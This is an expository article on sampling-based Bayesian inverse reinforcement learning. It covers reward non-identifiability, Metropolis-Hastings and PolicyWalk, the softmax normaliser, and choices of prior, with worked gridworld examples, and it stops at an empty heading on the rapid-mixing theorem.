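# Sampling-based Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and its assumptions

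## The problem of inferring rewards, and the tools it needs

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem is to find the reward function given the behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to answer it with a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess. Such a distribution seldom has a usable formula, so most methods draw random samples from it. Biologists have applied inverse reinforcement learning to animal behaviour, and engineers use it when a reward is hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship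 Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where a good driver trades off many aims at once and few people could say how much weight each aim should get.

### Markov decision processes

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities T(s, a, s′) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

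A gridworld with three squares in a row, A, B and C, shows how these fit together. The agent moves left or right and stays where it is if it walks into a wall. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in C and nothing for steps in A or B, and γ is 0.9.

The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect to collect from there on. An agent that reaches C and stays collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which sums to 10. The optimal Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. It obeys the Bellman equation, which relates the worth of an action now to the worth of the best action one step later:

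$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Moving right from B earns 0 now and puts the agent in C, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Moving left puts the agent in A, where the best action is to move back to B. A's value is 8.1, so the Q-value of moving left is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29.

| Square | Reward | Q* of left | Q* of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7.29 | 8.10 |
| B | 0 | 7.29 | 9.00 |
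| C | 1 | 9.10 | 10.00 |

A policy is optimal if it always picks an action with the highest Q-value in the current state, which here means going right everywhere. Since $Q^*$ appears on both sides of the equation, a computer normally finds it by repeated updating. This is very fast for three squares, but on a large problem it is the slow step, and each new candidate for R needs a fresh solution.

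### The inverse problem and its two tasks

Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. In Ramachandran and Amir's restatement, the task is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given a model of its environment and measurements of its sensory inputs and of its behaviour over time in varied circumstances. In control theory, Rudolf Kalman had already asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. The observer of an MDP typically knows everything about it except the reward function R, and has a set of demonstrations D, which are recorded state-action pairs.

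Ramachandran and Amir distinguish two goals. In reward learning, the aim is to learn the reward itself, for example because it describes what an animal or a poker opponent cares about. In apprenticeship learning, the aim is a policy, and the reward is a means of finding it. One could also copy the demonstrator's actions directly, which Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) call behavioural cloning in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. The argument for inferring a reward first is that it can still be used when the effects of actions change. If the gridworld's two controls were swapped, so that the action "right" moved the agent left, a learner that knew C was the goal could plan again and still get there, whereas one that followed a table of copied moves would end up at A and stay there.

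The two tasks also have different standards of success. An apprentice can do well with a reward that differs from its teacher's, as long as the resulting behaviour is good. But someone who wants to know a person's preferences needs the inferred reward to match them, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### Why there is no single answer

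Suppose an observer sees the agent in the gridworld go right from every square. A reward of 1 in C explains this, but so does a reward of 50 in C, or 1 in C and 0.5 in B. A reward of zero everywhere, or any other constant, also explains it, because every action then has the same Q-value and any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy and used a heuristic to address it, choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

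Several sensible rewards can explain the same behaviour, so ruling out degenerate ones such as the zero reward does not remove the ambiguity. In Ramachandran and Amir's four-state example, the demonstrator's preferred action from one state leads to s1, s2 or s3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and every other move is deterministic. The demonstrator keeps cycling through the states. The policy may be a way of getting back to a high reward at s1, but a high reward at s2 or s3 would also explain it.

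The problem remains even with unlimited demonstrations. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly, and that the demonstrator gives up some reward to keep its choices random, so the observer also sees how often it picks the worse actions. Even then, for any value function, exactly one reward yields both that value function and the observed policy. In the gridworld, for example, there are six unknown rewards if the reward may depend on the action as well as the square. The policy has two probabilities per square, but each pair must sum to one, so it provides only three independent numbers and leaves three unknowns free.

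How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and Abate prove that all the rewards compatible with a Boltzmann-rational policy (one that picks better actions more often, but not always) rank all policies in the same order. Someone who uses the inferred reward in the environment where the demonstrations took place therefore loses nothing by picking the wrong one. The guarantee is weaker for a perfectly optimal demonstrator. All compatible rewards then have the same optimal policies, but in nearly all MDPs they can rank the other policies differently. Even the stronger guarantee fails once the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, so the ambiguity does the most damage when a reward is transferred to a new environment, which is the use that makes rewards attractive.

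A single estimate of the reward doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) observe that deployed systems, such as those in Google Maps navigation and self-driving cars, generally learn only one reward. They want a distribution over rewards because many rewards fit equally well even with unlimited data, and real data are limited. With a distribution, a learner can choose a policy that performs well across the plausible rewards, or request a demonstration where the uncertainty is greatest.

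### Bayes' rule for a reward function

To get a distribution, one first states how plausible each reward function is before seeing any behaviour. This is the prior, p(R). One also needs the likelihood p(D | R), the probability that a demonstrator with reward R would have acted as recorded. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

$$p(R \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid R)\, p(R)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid R)\, p(R)\, dR$$

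The numerator is manageable to compute for one candidate R. A program solves the MDP to get the Q-values, then uses them to calculate the probability of the recorded actions. Bajgar and colleagues note that the transition probabilities cancel because the same factors appear in both the numerator and the denominator.

The obstacle is the denominator, the normalising constant, which sums the numerator over every possible reward function. Trying 100 values for each of the three squares would mean solving a million MDPs. Trying the same number of values per square on a ten-by-ten board would mean solving 100 to the power 100 MDPs, and in general no formula gives the sum without this enumeration.

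But p(D) is the same number for every R. Dividing the posterior density at one reward by the density at another cancels it:

$$\frac{p(R' \mid D)}{p(R \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid R')\, p(R')}{p(D \mid R)\, p(R)}$$

So we can compute how many times more plausible R′ is than R without knowing the absolute probability of either. If two rewards lead to identical behaviour, their likelihoods cancel as well, and the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their priors however many demonstrations we observe. More data therefore can't resolve the ambiguity between them, and any preference in the posterior comes from the prior.

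### Metropolis-Hastings

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) turns these ratios into samples. It takes a random walk through the space of reward functions, arranged so that in the long run the walk spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. The basic recipe is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, here in the form that *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) gives, with rewards as the objects to sample:

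1. Start at some reward function R.
2. Propose a new one, R′, by drawing from a proposal distribution q(R, R′), for example by adding a little random noise to R.
3. Compute the acceptance probability
$$a = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(R' \mid D)}{p(R \mid D)} \cdot \frac{q(R',R)}{q(R,R')}\right\}$$
4. Draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1. If u is below a, move to R′. Otherwise stay, and record R a second time.
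5. Return to step 2.

The factor with q corrects for proposals that are more likely in one direction than in the other. It equals 1 when the noise is symmetric.

Here is one such decision in the gridworld. The rewards of A and B are known to be 0, and the reward r of C is unknown, with a standard normal prior. The only demonstration is a single move right from B. The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so it picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their Q-values. The walk is at r = 0.5 and the proposal is r = 1. Solving the MDP for each value gives the move right a probability of 0.70 at r = 0.5 and 0.85 at r = 1, a ratio of 1.21. The prior density at 1 is 0.69 times the density at 0.5, so the product of the two ratios is 0.83. If the random draw is 0.60, the walk moves to 1, and if it is 0.90, the walk stays at 0.5.

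The return move from r = 1 to 0.5 helps explain why this rule produces the right distribution. Its ratio is 1/0.83, which exceeds 1, so the walk always accepts it. If the walk already visits the neighbourhood of 1 0.83 times as often as that of 0.5, as the posterior requires, then equally many moves go in each direction and the proportions don't change. This property, called detailed balance, holds for every pair of points, so the walk leaves the posterior unchanged.

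The size of the proposed steps needs tuning. Very small steps are nearly always accepted but explore the distribution slowly, while very large ones usually land in low-density regions and are rejected. The best acceptance rate is about 0.44 for a one-dimensional normal target and, under suitable assumptions, closer to 0.234 in many dimensions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo eases this trade-off by using the gradient of the log density to propose distant moves that still have a good chance of being accepted.

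### Knowing when to stop

The walk is guaranteed to sample from the right distribution in the limit, but every actual run is finite. The walk starts at an arbitrary reward, which may be very implausible, and its early samples reflect that start. Practitioners therefore discard an initial stretch of samples, called the burn-in.

The samples that remain are not independent, because each is a small step from the last or an exact repeat of it. Autocorrelation measures this: $\rho_k$ is the correlation between samples k steps apart. From it comes the effective sample size, roughly the number of independent draws that would estimate an average equally well:

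$$\text{ESS} = \frac{N}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \rho_k}$$

If the correlation is 0.9 between samples one step apart, 0.81 between samples two steps apart, and so on, the correlations sum to 9 and the denominator, one plus twice that sum, is 19. Ten thousand samples then estimate a mean about as precisely as 526 independent samples would.

Neither device can detect whether the walk has missed a whole region. To check for this, one runs several chains from widely scattered starting points and compares them. The long-chain version of the R-hat diagnostic adds the average variance within the chains to the variance between their means, divides the total by the average within-chain variance and takes the square root. The result is near 1 when all the chains have reached the same distribution. If four chains each have a variance of 1, but two have means near 0 and two have means near 3, R-hat is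 about 2.

R-hat can miss convergence failures. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) simulated four chains of a thousand draws and gave one of them a third of the others' variance, as if it had never reached the tails. Over a thousand repetitions, the traditional R-hat stayed well under 1.1, then the usual threshold. Their revised R-hat, which uses ranks and also checks spread, detects this fault. They recommend at least four chains, an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400.

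Those checks matter more than usual for rewards. Ramachandran and Amir describe the posterior in these problems as typically multimodal, meaning that it has several separate peaks. In their four-state example, a single chain could stay near the peak where s1 is valuable, and its own statistics would show no problem. When chains sit in different peaks, the effective sample size as Vehtari and colleagues compute it falls to about the number of peaks found. This is a clear warning, but it doesn't appear if all the chains end up in the same peak.

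### What the modeller has to choose

Even a perfect sampler only draws from the posterior it is given, and defining that posterior involves choices that the demonstrations don't settle, including the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero when most states probably have almost no reward, and one with peaks at high and low rewards when the task has a few goals. Because many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations, more data never completely removes the prior's influence.

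Inferring rewards also requires a model of how the demonstrator's reward leads to behaviour, because the likelihood cannot be defined without one. Most work assumes that the demonstrator chooses optimally or nearly optimally, and Skalse and Abate regard every such model as wrong to some degree about people.

The modeller must also decide which quantities to treat as independent. The probability of a whole record of behaviour is easy to compute if it is a product with one factor for each action. This requires the actions to be conditionally independent, meaning that once the reward is known, one action carries no information about the next. Ramachandran and Amir justify the product by supposing that the demonstrator follows a fixed policy, unaffected by what it did or saw earlier. Bajgar and colleagues simply assume independence given the optimal Q-values. A demonstrator who is still learning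 the task, or who repeats a move out of habit, fits neither description.

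## How a demonstration becomes evidence about a reward

Ramachandran and Amir make two assumptions about the demonstrator. First, it tries to maximise its total reward, so it doesn't, for instance, make random moves to explore. Second, it follows a stationary policy, a fixed rule for choosing actions, so they can multiply the probabilities of its separate actions. A program that has finished learning a task by reinforcement learning could meet both conditions.

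Neither assumption determines how probable any one action is. If the observer modelled the demonstrator as always acting optimally, a single mistake would give the true reward a likelihood of zero. Ramachandran and Amir instead let the probability of an action grow exponentially with its optimal Q-value. The rationality coefficient β sets the rate of growth, and they interpret it as the observer's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. They justify the exponential only by saying that it satisfies the assumptions and is easy to reason with.

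In the form that Bajgar and colleagues and other later authors use, the probability of one action is

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q^*(s,b)}}$$

where the sum runs over every action b available in state s. This is the softmax rule, which the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator follows. The likelihood of the record multiplies one such factor for each observed action:

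$$p(D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q^*(s,b)}}$$

With two actions, the rule gives the better one probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ is the gap between their Q-values, or the value lost by choosing the worse action. Mistakes are therefore more common when Δ is smaller. In the three-square gridworld with β = 1, the demonstrator moves right 85% of the time from B, where Δ is 1.71, but 69% of the time from A, where Δ is 0.81.

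Under this rule, doubling every reward doubles every gap, which changes behaviour exactly as doubling β would. An observer can therefore learn only the product of β and the reward scale from the demonstrations, and has to determine β some other way to learn how large the rewards are.

Using a different model of the demonstrator changes only the likelihood in Bayes' rule. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) mentions one model in which the probability of a whole trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and another in which the demonstrator is rational apart from occasional deviations.

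### One choice, then two

Suppose a walker reaches a fork where one path leads to a café and the other to a library. An observer is considering two reward functions, "coffee" and "books". The café path's Q-value is 1 higher than the library path's under the "coffee" reward and 1 lower under the "books" reward. The observer finds the two rewards equally plausible and takes β to be 2.

The walker goes to the café. A coffee lover would do this with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, and a book lover with probability 0.12. The priors are equal and these two likelihoods happen to sum to one, so the likelihoods are also the posterior probabilities of the two rewards.

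If the walker returns to the fork and chooses the café again, the likelihoods become 0.88² and 0.12², and the posterior probability of "coffee" rises to about 0.98. Each visit to the café multiplies the odds of "coffee" by e², about 7.4, and each visit to the library divides them by the same amount, so one visit to each would return the odds to even.

How much the observer learns depends on β. At β = 0.5, the first trip to the café would have raised the probability of "coffee" to only 0.62. How much the observer learns also depends on whether one reward favors the observed action more strongly than the other does. If the walker crosses a road to reach the fork, and both rewards make crossing better than turning back by the same margin, the crossing does not change the odds.

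### The normalising constant depends on the reward

Ramachandran and Amir didn't write the likelihood with the sum over actions. Their version for k observed actions is

$$p(D \mid R) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{i=1}^{k} Q^*(s_i, a_i)\Big)$$

with Z described only as the appropriate normalising constant. They then merge Z with p(D) into a single constant and observe that a sampler needs only ratios of densities, so the constant drops out.

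The constant p(D) cancels when the sampler compares two candidate rewards, but Z does not. Z is the product, over the recorded states, of the sums in the softmax denominators. Those sums contain Q-values, which depend on R, so Z has a different value for each candidate reward.

Omitting the denominators can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the coffee reward gives Q-values of 1 for the café and 0 for the library, and the books reward gives 5 and 6. The gaps are still +1 and −1, so the softmax likelihoods after one visit to the café are still 0.88 and 0.12. Without the denominators, the observer compares e² with e¹⁰ and concludes that "books" is nearly 3,000 times as plausible as "coffee", even though the walker chose the café. This happens only because the books reward gives both destinations higher Q-values.

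A constant shift shows the same fault in general form. Adding c to the reward of every state adds c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ), to every Q-value. No preference between actions changes, so behaviour doesn't either. In the softmax, the factor exp(βc/(1 − γ)) appears above and below the line and cancels. In the unnormalised version it stays, and k observed actions multiply the likelihood by

$$\exp\left(\frac{\beta k c}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

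In the gridworld, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1, adding 0.1 to the reward of each of the three squares makes three observed moves look 20 times as likely. With twenty moves, the factor is about 485 million.

An ordinary prior does little to prevent this upward drift. Suppose each square has an independent standard normal prior, and the reward is 1 in C and 0 elsewhere. After three moves, the constant shift that maximises the unnormalised posterior is about +9.7 on every square, almost ten standard deviations from the prior mean. A uniform prior with hard limits stops the drift, but only by concentrating the posterior towards the upper limit.

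Dropping the sum is equivalent to keeping the correct likelihood and multiplying the prior by Z(R). The resulting prior favours generous rewards, and does so more strongly with every observation. Ramachandran and Amir's proof that their sampler converges quickly also drops the constant. They don't say whether the code for their experiments did too.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, criticised the exponential term as an "ad hoc choice" and probably the weakest point of the approach. They allowed that a maximum-entropy argument might support it, but noted that the established maximum-entropy method doesn't use the value function this way. Their own model places an explicit distribution over policies between the reward and the actions, and in practice they use the softmax with its denominator. When they reimplemented the 2007 method,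 they accepted or rejected proposals using the unnormalised ratio, and the result improved only slightly on the reward they started from. They blamed a restrictive prior, but the missing denominator could also have contributed, and their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

Later authors mostly corrected the formula without saying so. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, both credit the 2007 work with a likelihood that includes the sum over actions. In a problem with few actions, there is no reason to omit the sum, since solving the MDP already produces every Q-value it needs.

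### When the sum is an integral

The sum becomes hard to compute when each demonstration is a continuous motion, such as a person guiding a robot arm. The denominator is then an integral over every motion the person could have made, and it changes with the reward. Statisticians call such a posterior doubly intractable, because neither this integral nor p(D) has a usable formula. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which infers a designer's true aims from the reward function the designer wrote down, has the same difficulty. It describes the normalizing constant as a form of calibration that keeps a reward function from gaining an advantage by raising the reward of all trajectories at once.

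*Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) shows how omitting the normaliser can mislead a robot that has to learn, from one demonstrated angle, whether its teacher wants a cup carried horizontally or vertically. If the teacher wants the cup horizontal, the reward runs from −5 at the best angle to about −12.9 at the worst. If the teacher wants it vertical, the reward runs from 0 to about −1.6. Suppose the teacher holds the cup exactly horizontal and β = 1. Without the normaliser, the robot compares e⁻⁵ with e⁻¹·⁵⁷ and becomes 97% sure that the cup should be vertical. Dividing each number by the integral of the corresponding exponentiated reward over all angles makes the robot 95% sure that the cup should be horizontal, which is correct.

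One can safely ignore the normaliser when it has the same value for every reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the weight vector has length one, this requires the feature totals of the possible trajectories to form a sphere centred on zero. Few real tasks come close to meeting this condition.

There are several ways to approximate the integral. One is to average over randomly chosen trajectories. Another is to use the score of the best trajectory in its place, which would make the robot 83% sure of "horizontal" in the cup example and becomes exact as β grows. Hoegerman and Losey favour a third method, double Metropolis-Hastings. With a single demonstration ξ, the sampler proposes a reward θ′ to replace the current θ, simulates a trajectory ξ′ from a demonstrator who has reward θ′, and uses the ratio

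$$\frac{P(\theta')\,P(\xi \mid \theta')\,P(\xi' \mid \theta)}{P(\theta)\,P(\xi \mid \theta)\,P(\xi' \mid \theta')}$$

Each normaliser now appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so both cancel and neither has to be computed. But every step requires a simulation, which itself needs a short run of MCMC.

Hoegerman and Losey tested the methods on three simulated robot tasks: pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee. In each task, 100 simulated teachers each gave three demonstrations, at a low and a high β. Ignoring the normaliser produced the largest error in the inferred reward throughout, and double Metropolis-Hastings produced the smallest. Hoegerman and Losey overstate how common this omission is. They list *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) among the works that may not account for the normaliser, but its published likelihood includes the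 sum over actions.

### Choosing a prior

With the denominator in place, adding the same constant to every square's reward leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the prior alone determines which of these shifted rewards are more probable. If the demonstrator's reward is 1 in C and 0 elsewhere, then under a standard normal prior on each square's reward, the most probable shifted version has 2/3 in C and −1/3 in A and B. A square can therefore have a negative inferred reward even if the demonstrator doesn't dislike it.

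Ramachandran and Amir suggest using the same independent prior for each state's reward when the modeller has no further information. They base this on the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the least committed distribution that fits the known facts. Their Ising prior and the later Gaussian-process priors do not assume independence between states.

| Prior | Density, up to a constant | What it encodes |
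|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 for rewards between $-R_{max}$ and $R_{max}$ | Only the range is known |
| Gaussian | $\exp(-r^2/2\sigma^2)$ | Most rewards are small and large ones are very rare |
| Laplace | $\exp(-\lvert r\rvert/2\sigma)$ | Most rewards are near zero, with occasional large ones |
| Beta | $1/\sqrt{x(1-x)}$, with $x = r/R_{max}$ | Rewards lie near one end of the range or the other |
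| Ising | $\exp(-J\sum R(s)R(s') - H\sum R(s))$ | Neighbouring states have related rewards |
| Gaussian process | Jointly normal, with covariance set by the features | States with similar features have similar rewards |

A uniform prior is a common default. Brown and Niekum note that the prior can encode knowledge of the task, but they assume a uniform one and leave the alternatives to future work. They also rescale the feature weights so that their absolute values sum to one, because otherwise scaling up the weights could make any loss measured in units of reward arbitrarily large.

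A uniform prior over rewards can favour some behaviours over others. For example, suppose a road forks into a left branch that ends at X and a right branch that forks again and ends at Y or Z, with all three places equally far away. If only these places carry reward, and their rewards are independent and uniform, each has a one-in-three chance of being the best. Turning right at the first fork is therefore optimal with probability 2/3 before any demonstration. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proves that such imbalances can arise for both optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators.

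Their remedy is to bound the optimal values of states, and how much worse each action is than the best one, instead of the rewards themselves. A uniform prior over the rewards within those bounds gives equal weight to every deterministic policy if the demonstrator is optimal, and to every policy that gives each action at least some minimum probability if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. This prior depends on the environment and the model of the demonstrator, so it may not weight policies equally in a different environment. Lazzati and Metelli accept this because they regard the prior as a mathematical tool for a learner with no background knowledge. Someone who believes that X, Y and Z are equally likely to be worth visiting should expect more right turns, so they have no bias to correct.

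Ramachandran and Amir also suggest an unbounded flat prior for modellers who don't want to specify $R_{max}$. Lazzati and Metelli reject it because the set of rewards that fit the behaviour is unbounded, so the integral over it diverges. For example, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged, however large the constant, so the integral over all such shifts is infinite. The posterior therefore doesn't exist under this prior, although a sampler would still run and produce numbers.

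One reason to centre a Gaussian prior on zero is the expectation that most rewards are negligible. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that where the data carry little information about a state, the estimated reward stays near zero, which is generally safer than assuming incentives in states the agents never reach.

The two priors differ in how they treat concentrated rewards. A Gaussian prior with σ = 1 makes two states with reward 1 each about 2.7 times as plausible as one state with reward 2 and another with 0. A Laplace prior makes the two cases equally plausible, so it is the better choice if a few states may matter a lot.

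Choi and Kim tested how much a correct prior helps. They drew the weights of a gridworld's reward from a Gaussian and ran the Bayesian method with that Gaussian as its prior, then with a uniform prior. In all four settings where they ran both, the correct prior cut the error in the weights to about a quarter, for example from 3.27 to 0.86. The policies' loss of value fell in the two settings with more weights but rose in the other two, in one case from 1.38 to 2.21. A prior can thus bring the estimated reward much closer to the true one without improving the behaviour computed from it. The test also gives the Gaussian prior an advantage it would not have in practice, since nobody outside a simulation knows the distribution that produced the reward.

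Ramachandran and Amir intend the two-peaked Beta prior for tasks with a few goals, where they expect most other states to have low or negative rewards. Their printed formula only partly fits this description. It puts about 20% of its probability in each of the lowest and highest tenths of the range, so on average it produces as many goals as ordinary states. It also excludes negative rewards. A Beta distribution skewed toward low rewards would better represent tasks with few goals.

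### Rewards that vary together

In many tasks, the reward of one state tells us something about the rewards of others. Ramachandran and Amir's example is an adventure game in which an agent explores a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding traps and guards. A state records the agent's position along with facts such as whether it has a key and whether a door is locked. Two states that differ in a single fact are neighbours, and they often have similar rewards, since picking up a treasure chest is worth the same whether or not some door is locked.

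To express this, they borrow the Ising model from physics, where it describes how neighbouring atoms in a magnet tend to align. The coupling J controls how strongly neighbours influence each other, and H moves the general level of the rewards up or down. In the printed formula, a positive J penalises neighbours that agree. With J = −0.5, two neighbours with rewards of 1 and 1 are about 2.7 times as plausible as two with rewards of 1 and −1, and J = +0.5 reverses the preference. Implementing the prior for its stated purpose therefore requires either a negative J or removing the minus sign before J.

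"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests the Ising prior on games generated by filling dungeons with objects from a common-sense knowledge base. It reports that this prior recovered the rewards significantly better than uniform and Gaussian priors on problems of roughly 10 to 1,000 states. The paper shows this in a set of curves, but doesn't give the values of the prior's parameters, J and H, or any measure of how well the resulting policies performed. Neighbouring states in these games tended to have related rewards, as the prior assumes. The test therefore supports using such knowledge when it is right, but doesn't show how much harm the prior does when neighbouring states have unrelated rewards.

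A Gaussian process replaces the fixed list of neighbours with a measure of similarity. It treats the rewards of any set of states as jointly normal, with a correlation that weakens as their features grow further apart. In the version by Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, the covariance between states with feature vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ is, before a small correction for numerical stability,

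$$k(x_i, x_j) = v \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,(x_i-x_j)^{\top} \Lambda\, (x_i-x_j)\right)$$

Here v is the overall variance and Λ is a diagonal matrix with one weight per feature. The method learns these weights along with the rewards. If a feature's weight falls to zero, states that differ only in that feature must have the same reward, so the learned weights show which features matter to the demonstrator. The method uses gradient-based optimisation instead of sampling to search for the single most probable solution, and its likelihood comes from the maximum-entropy model of behaviour.

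Levine and colleagues tested the method on 32-by-32 grids containing coloured objects. The true reward was positive near objects of both of two particular colours, negative near only the first, and zero elsewhere. Other colours did not affect the reward. Given 16 or more demonstrated paths of eight steps each, the method learned rewards that led to behaviour as good as the true reward would have produced. The learned rewards also worked well on new grids. Maximum-entropy methods that add up weighted features did worse, probably in large part because a weighted sum has trouble expressing "near both colours".

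*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) uses a separate Gaussian process for each action, so the reward can depend on the agent's action as well as its state. In either version, the quality of the prior depends on the features. If two states have similar features but differ in something the demonstrator cares about, the process pulls their rewards toward each other.

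## PolicyWalk, the first sampler

Ramachandran and Amir designed PolicyWalk, a Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, to sample from the posterior. It moves over a grid of reward vectors, changing one state's reward at a time. It also tracks the optimal policy for the current rewards. A small change in one reward often leaves that policy optimal, in which case the sampler can skip the slow step of re-solving the MDP.

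### The algorithm line by line

A reward vector lists one reward for each of the MDP's N states. The grid consists of the vectors whose entries are all whole multiples of a step size δ. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and δ is 0.5, each state has five possible rewards, so an MDP with three states has 125 grid points. PolicyWalk runs as follows:

1. Pick a random grid point R.
2. Find a policy π that is optimal for R by policy iteration. This method computes the value of following a policy, switches to any action that looks better under those values, and repeats until nothing changes.
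3. Propose a neighbour R′ by picking one state at random and adding δ to its reward or subtracting δ from it.
4. Compute the Q-values of π under R′, meaning the value of taking each action once and following π afterwards.
5. If no action beats the one π chooses, π is still optimal and these Q-values are the optimal ones. Otherwise, run policy iteration again, starting from π, to get a new policy π′.
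6. Move to R′, and adopt π′ if there is one, with probability min{1, p(R′ | D)/p(R | D)}. Otherwise keep both R and π.
7. Return to step 3.

PolicyWalk takes its definition of a neighbour from the grid walk, a standard random walk that Vempala (2005) describes in *Geometric Random Walks*. Each point has 2N neighbours, and proposals are symmetric, so the acceptance rule needs no correction factor. If a proposal falls outside the permitted range, its prior density is zero and the walk stays where it is.

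These stays keep the walk from alternating forever between two halves of the grid, which it would otherwise do because each move changes the sum of the rewards by exactly one step. Vempala prevents the alternation by making the walk stay put half the time. PolicyWalk has no such rule, but its rejections also break the alternation.

### Two steps in the three-square gridworld

This example reuses the gridworld with squares A, B and C, with γ = 0.9, β = 1 and a single demonstrated move right from B. The prior is uniform between −1 and 1, and δ is 0.5. The walk starts with rewards of 0, 0 and 1, which make going right optimal in every square.

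Suppose the first proposal raises A's reward to 0.5. Under the current policy, A is now worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6. Bumping into the wall once before going right would be worth only 0.5 + 0.9 × 8.6 = 8.24. Going right is still better in B and C too, so the sampler does no planning. The demonstrated move has become a little less likely, and the ratio of the posteriors is 0.92. If the random draw is 0.50, the walk moves to the proposed reward.

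The second proposal raises A's reward again, to 1. Following the old policy from A is worth 9.1, but moving left into the wall once before following it is worth 9.19, so the policy is no longer optimal. Policy iteration switches A's action to left, which makes A worth 10. Left and right from B are now equally good, so nothing else needs to change. The ratio is 0.64. If the draw is 0.70, the walk stays at its previous rewards, records them a second time and goes back to the old policy.

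| Rewards of A, B, C | Q* of left from B | Q* of right from B | Probability of right from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 7.29 | 9.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.5, 0, 1 | 7.74 | 9.00 | 0.78 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0.50 |

If the sampler had kept the old policy in the second step, it would have computed a value of only 8.19 for going left from B. The ratio would have been 0.89, and the walk would have wrongly moved. The outcome would also have changed if the sampler had used the likelihood as Ramachandran and Amir printed it, without the softmax denominator. The Q-value of the demonstrated action is 9 in all three rows, so the sampler would have accepted both proposals with certainty.

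### What a step costs

For a fixed policy, the values are a linear function of the rewards:

$$V^{\pi} = (I - \gamma T^{\pi})^{-1} R$$

Here $T^{\pi}$ is the table of transition probabilities under π. Each entry of the inverse matrix is the expected discounted number of visits to one state when starting from another. In the gridworld, going right everywhere gives V(A) = R(A) + 0.9 R(B) + 8.1 R(C). When a single reward changes, a program that stores the corresponding coefficients for the Q-values can update each Q-value with one multiplication and one addition. With 1,000 states and four actions, that means 4,000 updates, whereas solving the equations from scratch takes on the order of a billion operations.

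Changing the policy takes more computation. If π changes in one state, a standard formula updates the coefficients in roughly N² operations per action, or a few million in this example. Ramachandran and Amir expect the new policy to differ only slightly from the old one, so a few rounds of policy iteration should suffice. They don't report how often the check in step 5 fails. It should fail more often in large problems, because with more states there are more places where two actions are nearly tied and a small change in reward could alter which is better.

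Later authors, including Michini (2013) in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* and Bajgar and colleagues, tend to describe PolicyWalk as solving the whole MDP at every step. This overstates how much computation the published algorithm needs, because it plans again only when the old policy fails the check.

The number of steps may matter more than the computation each one takes. A random walk takes about n² steps to get n steps away from its start. With δ = 0.05, moving one reward by 1 means moving it 20 steps of δ, which takes about 400 changes to that reward. If there are 100 states, the sampler picks any given state about once in 100 proposals, so the move takes about 40,000 steps even if the sampler accepts every proposal.

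### The rapid-mixing theorem

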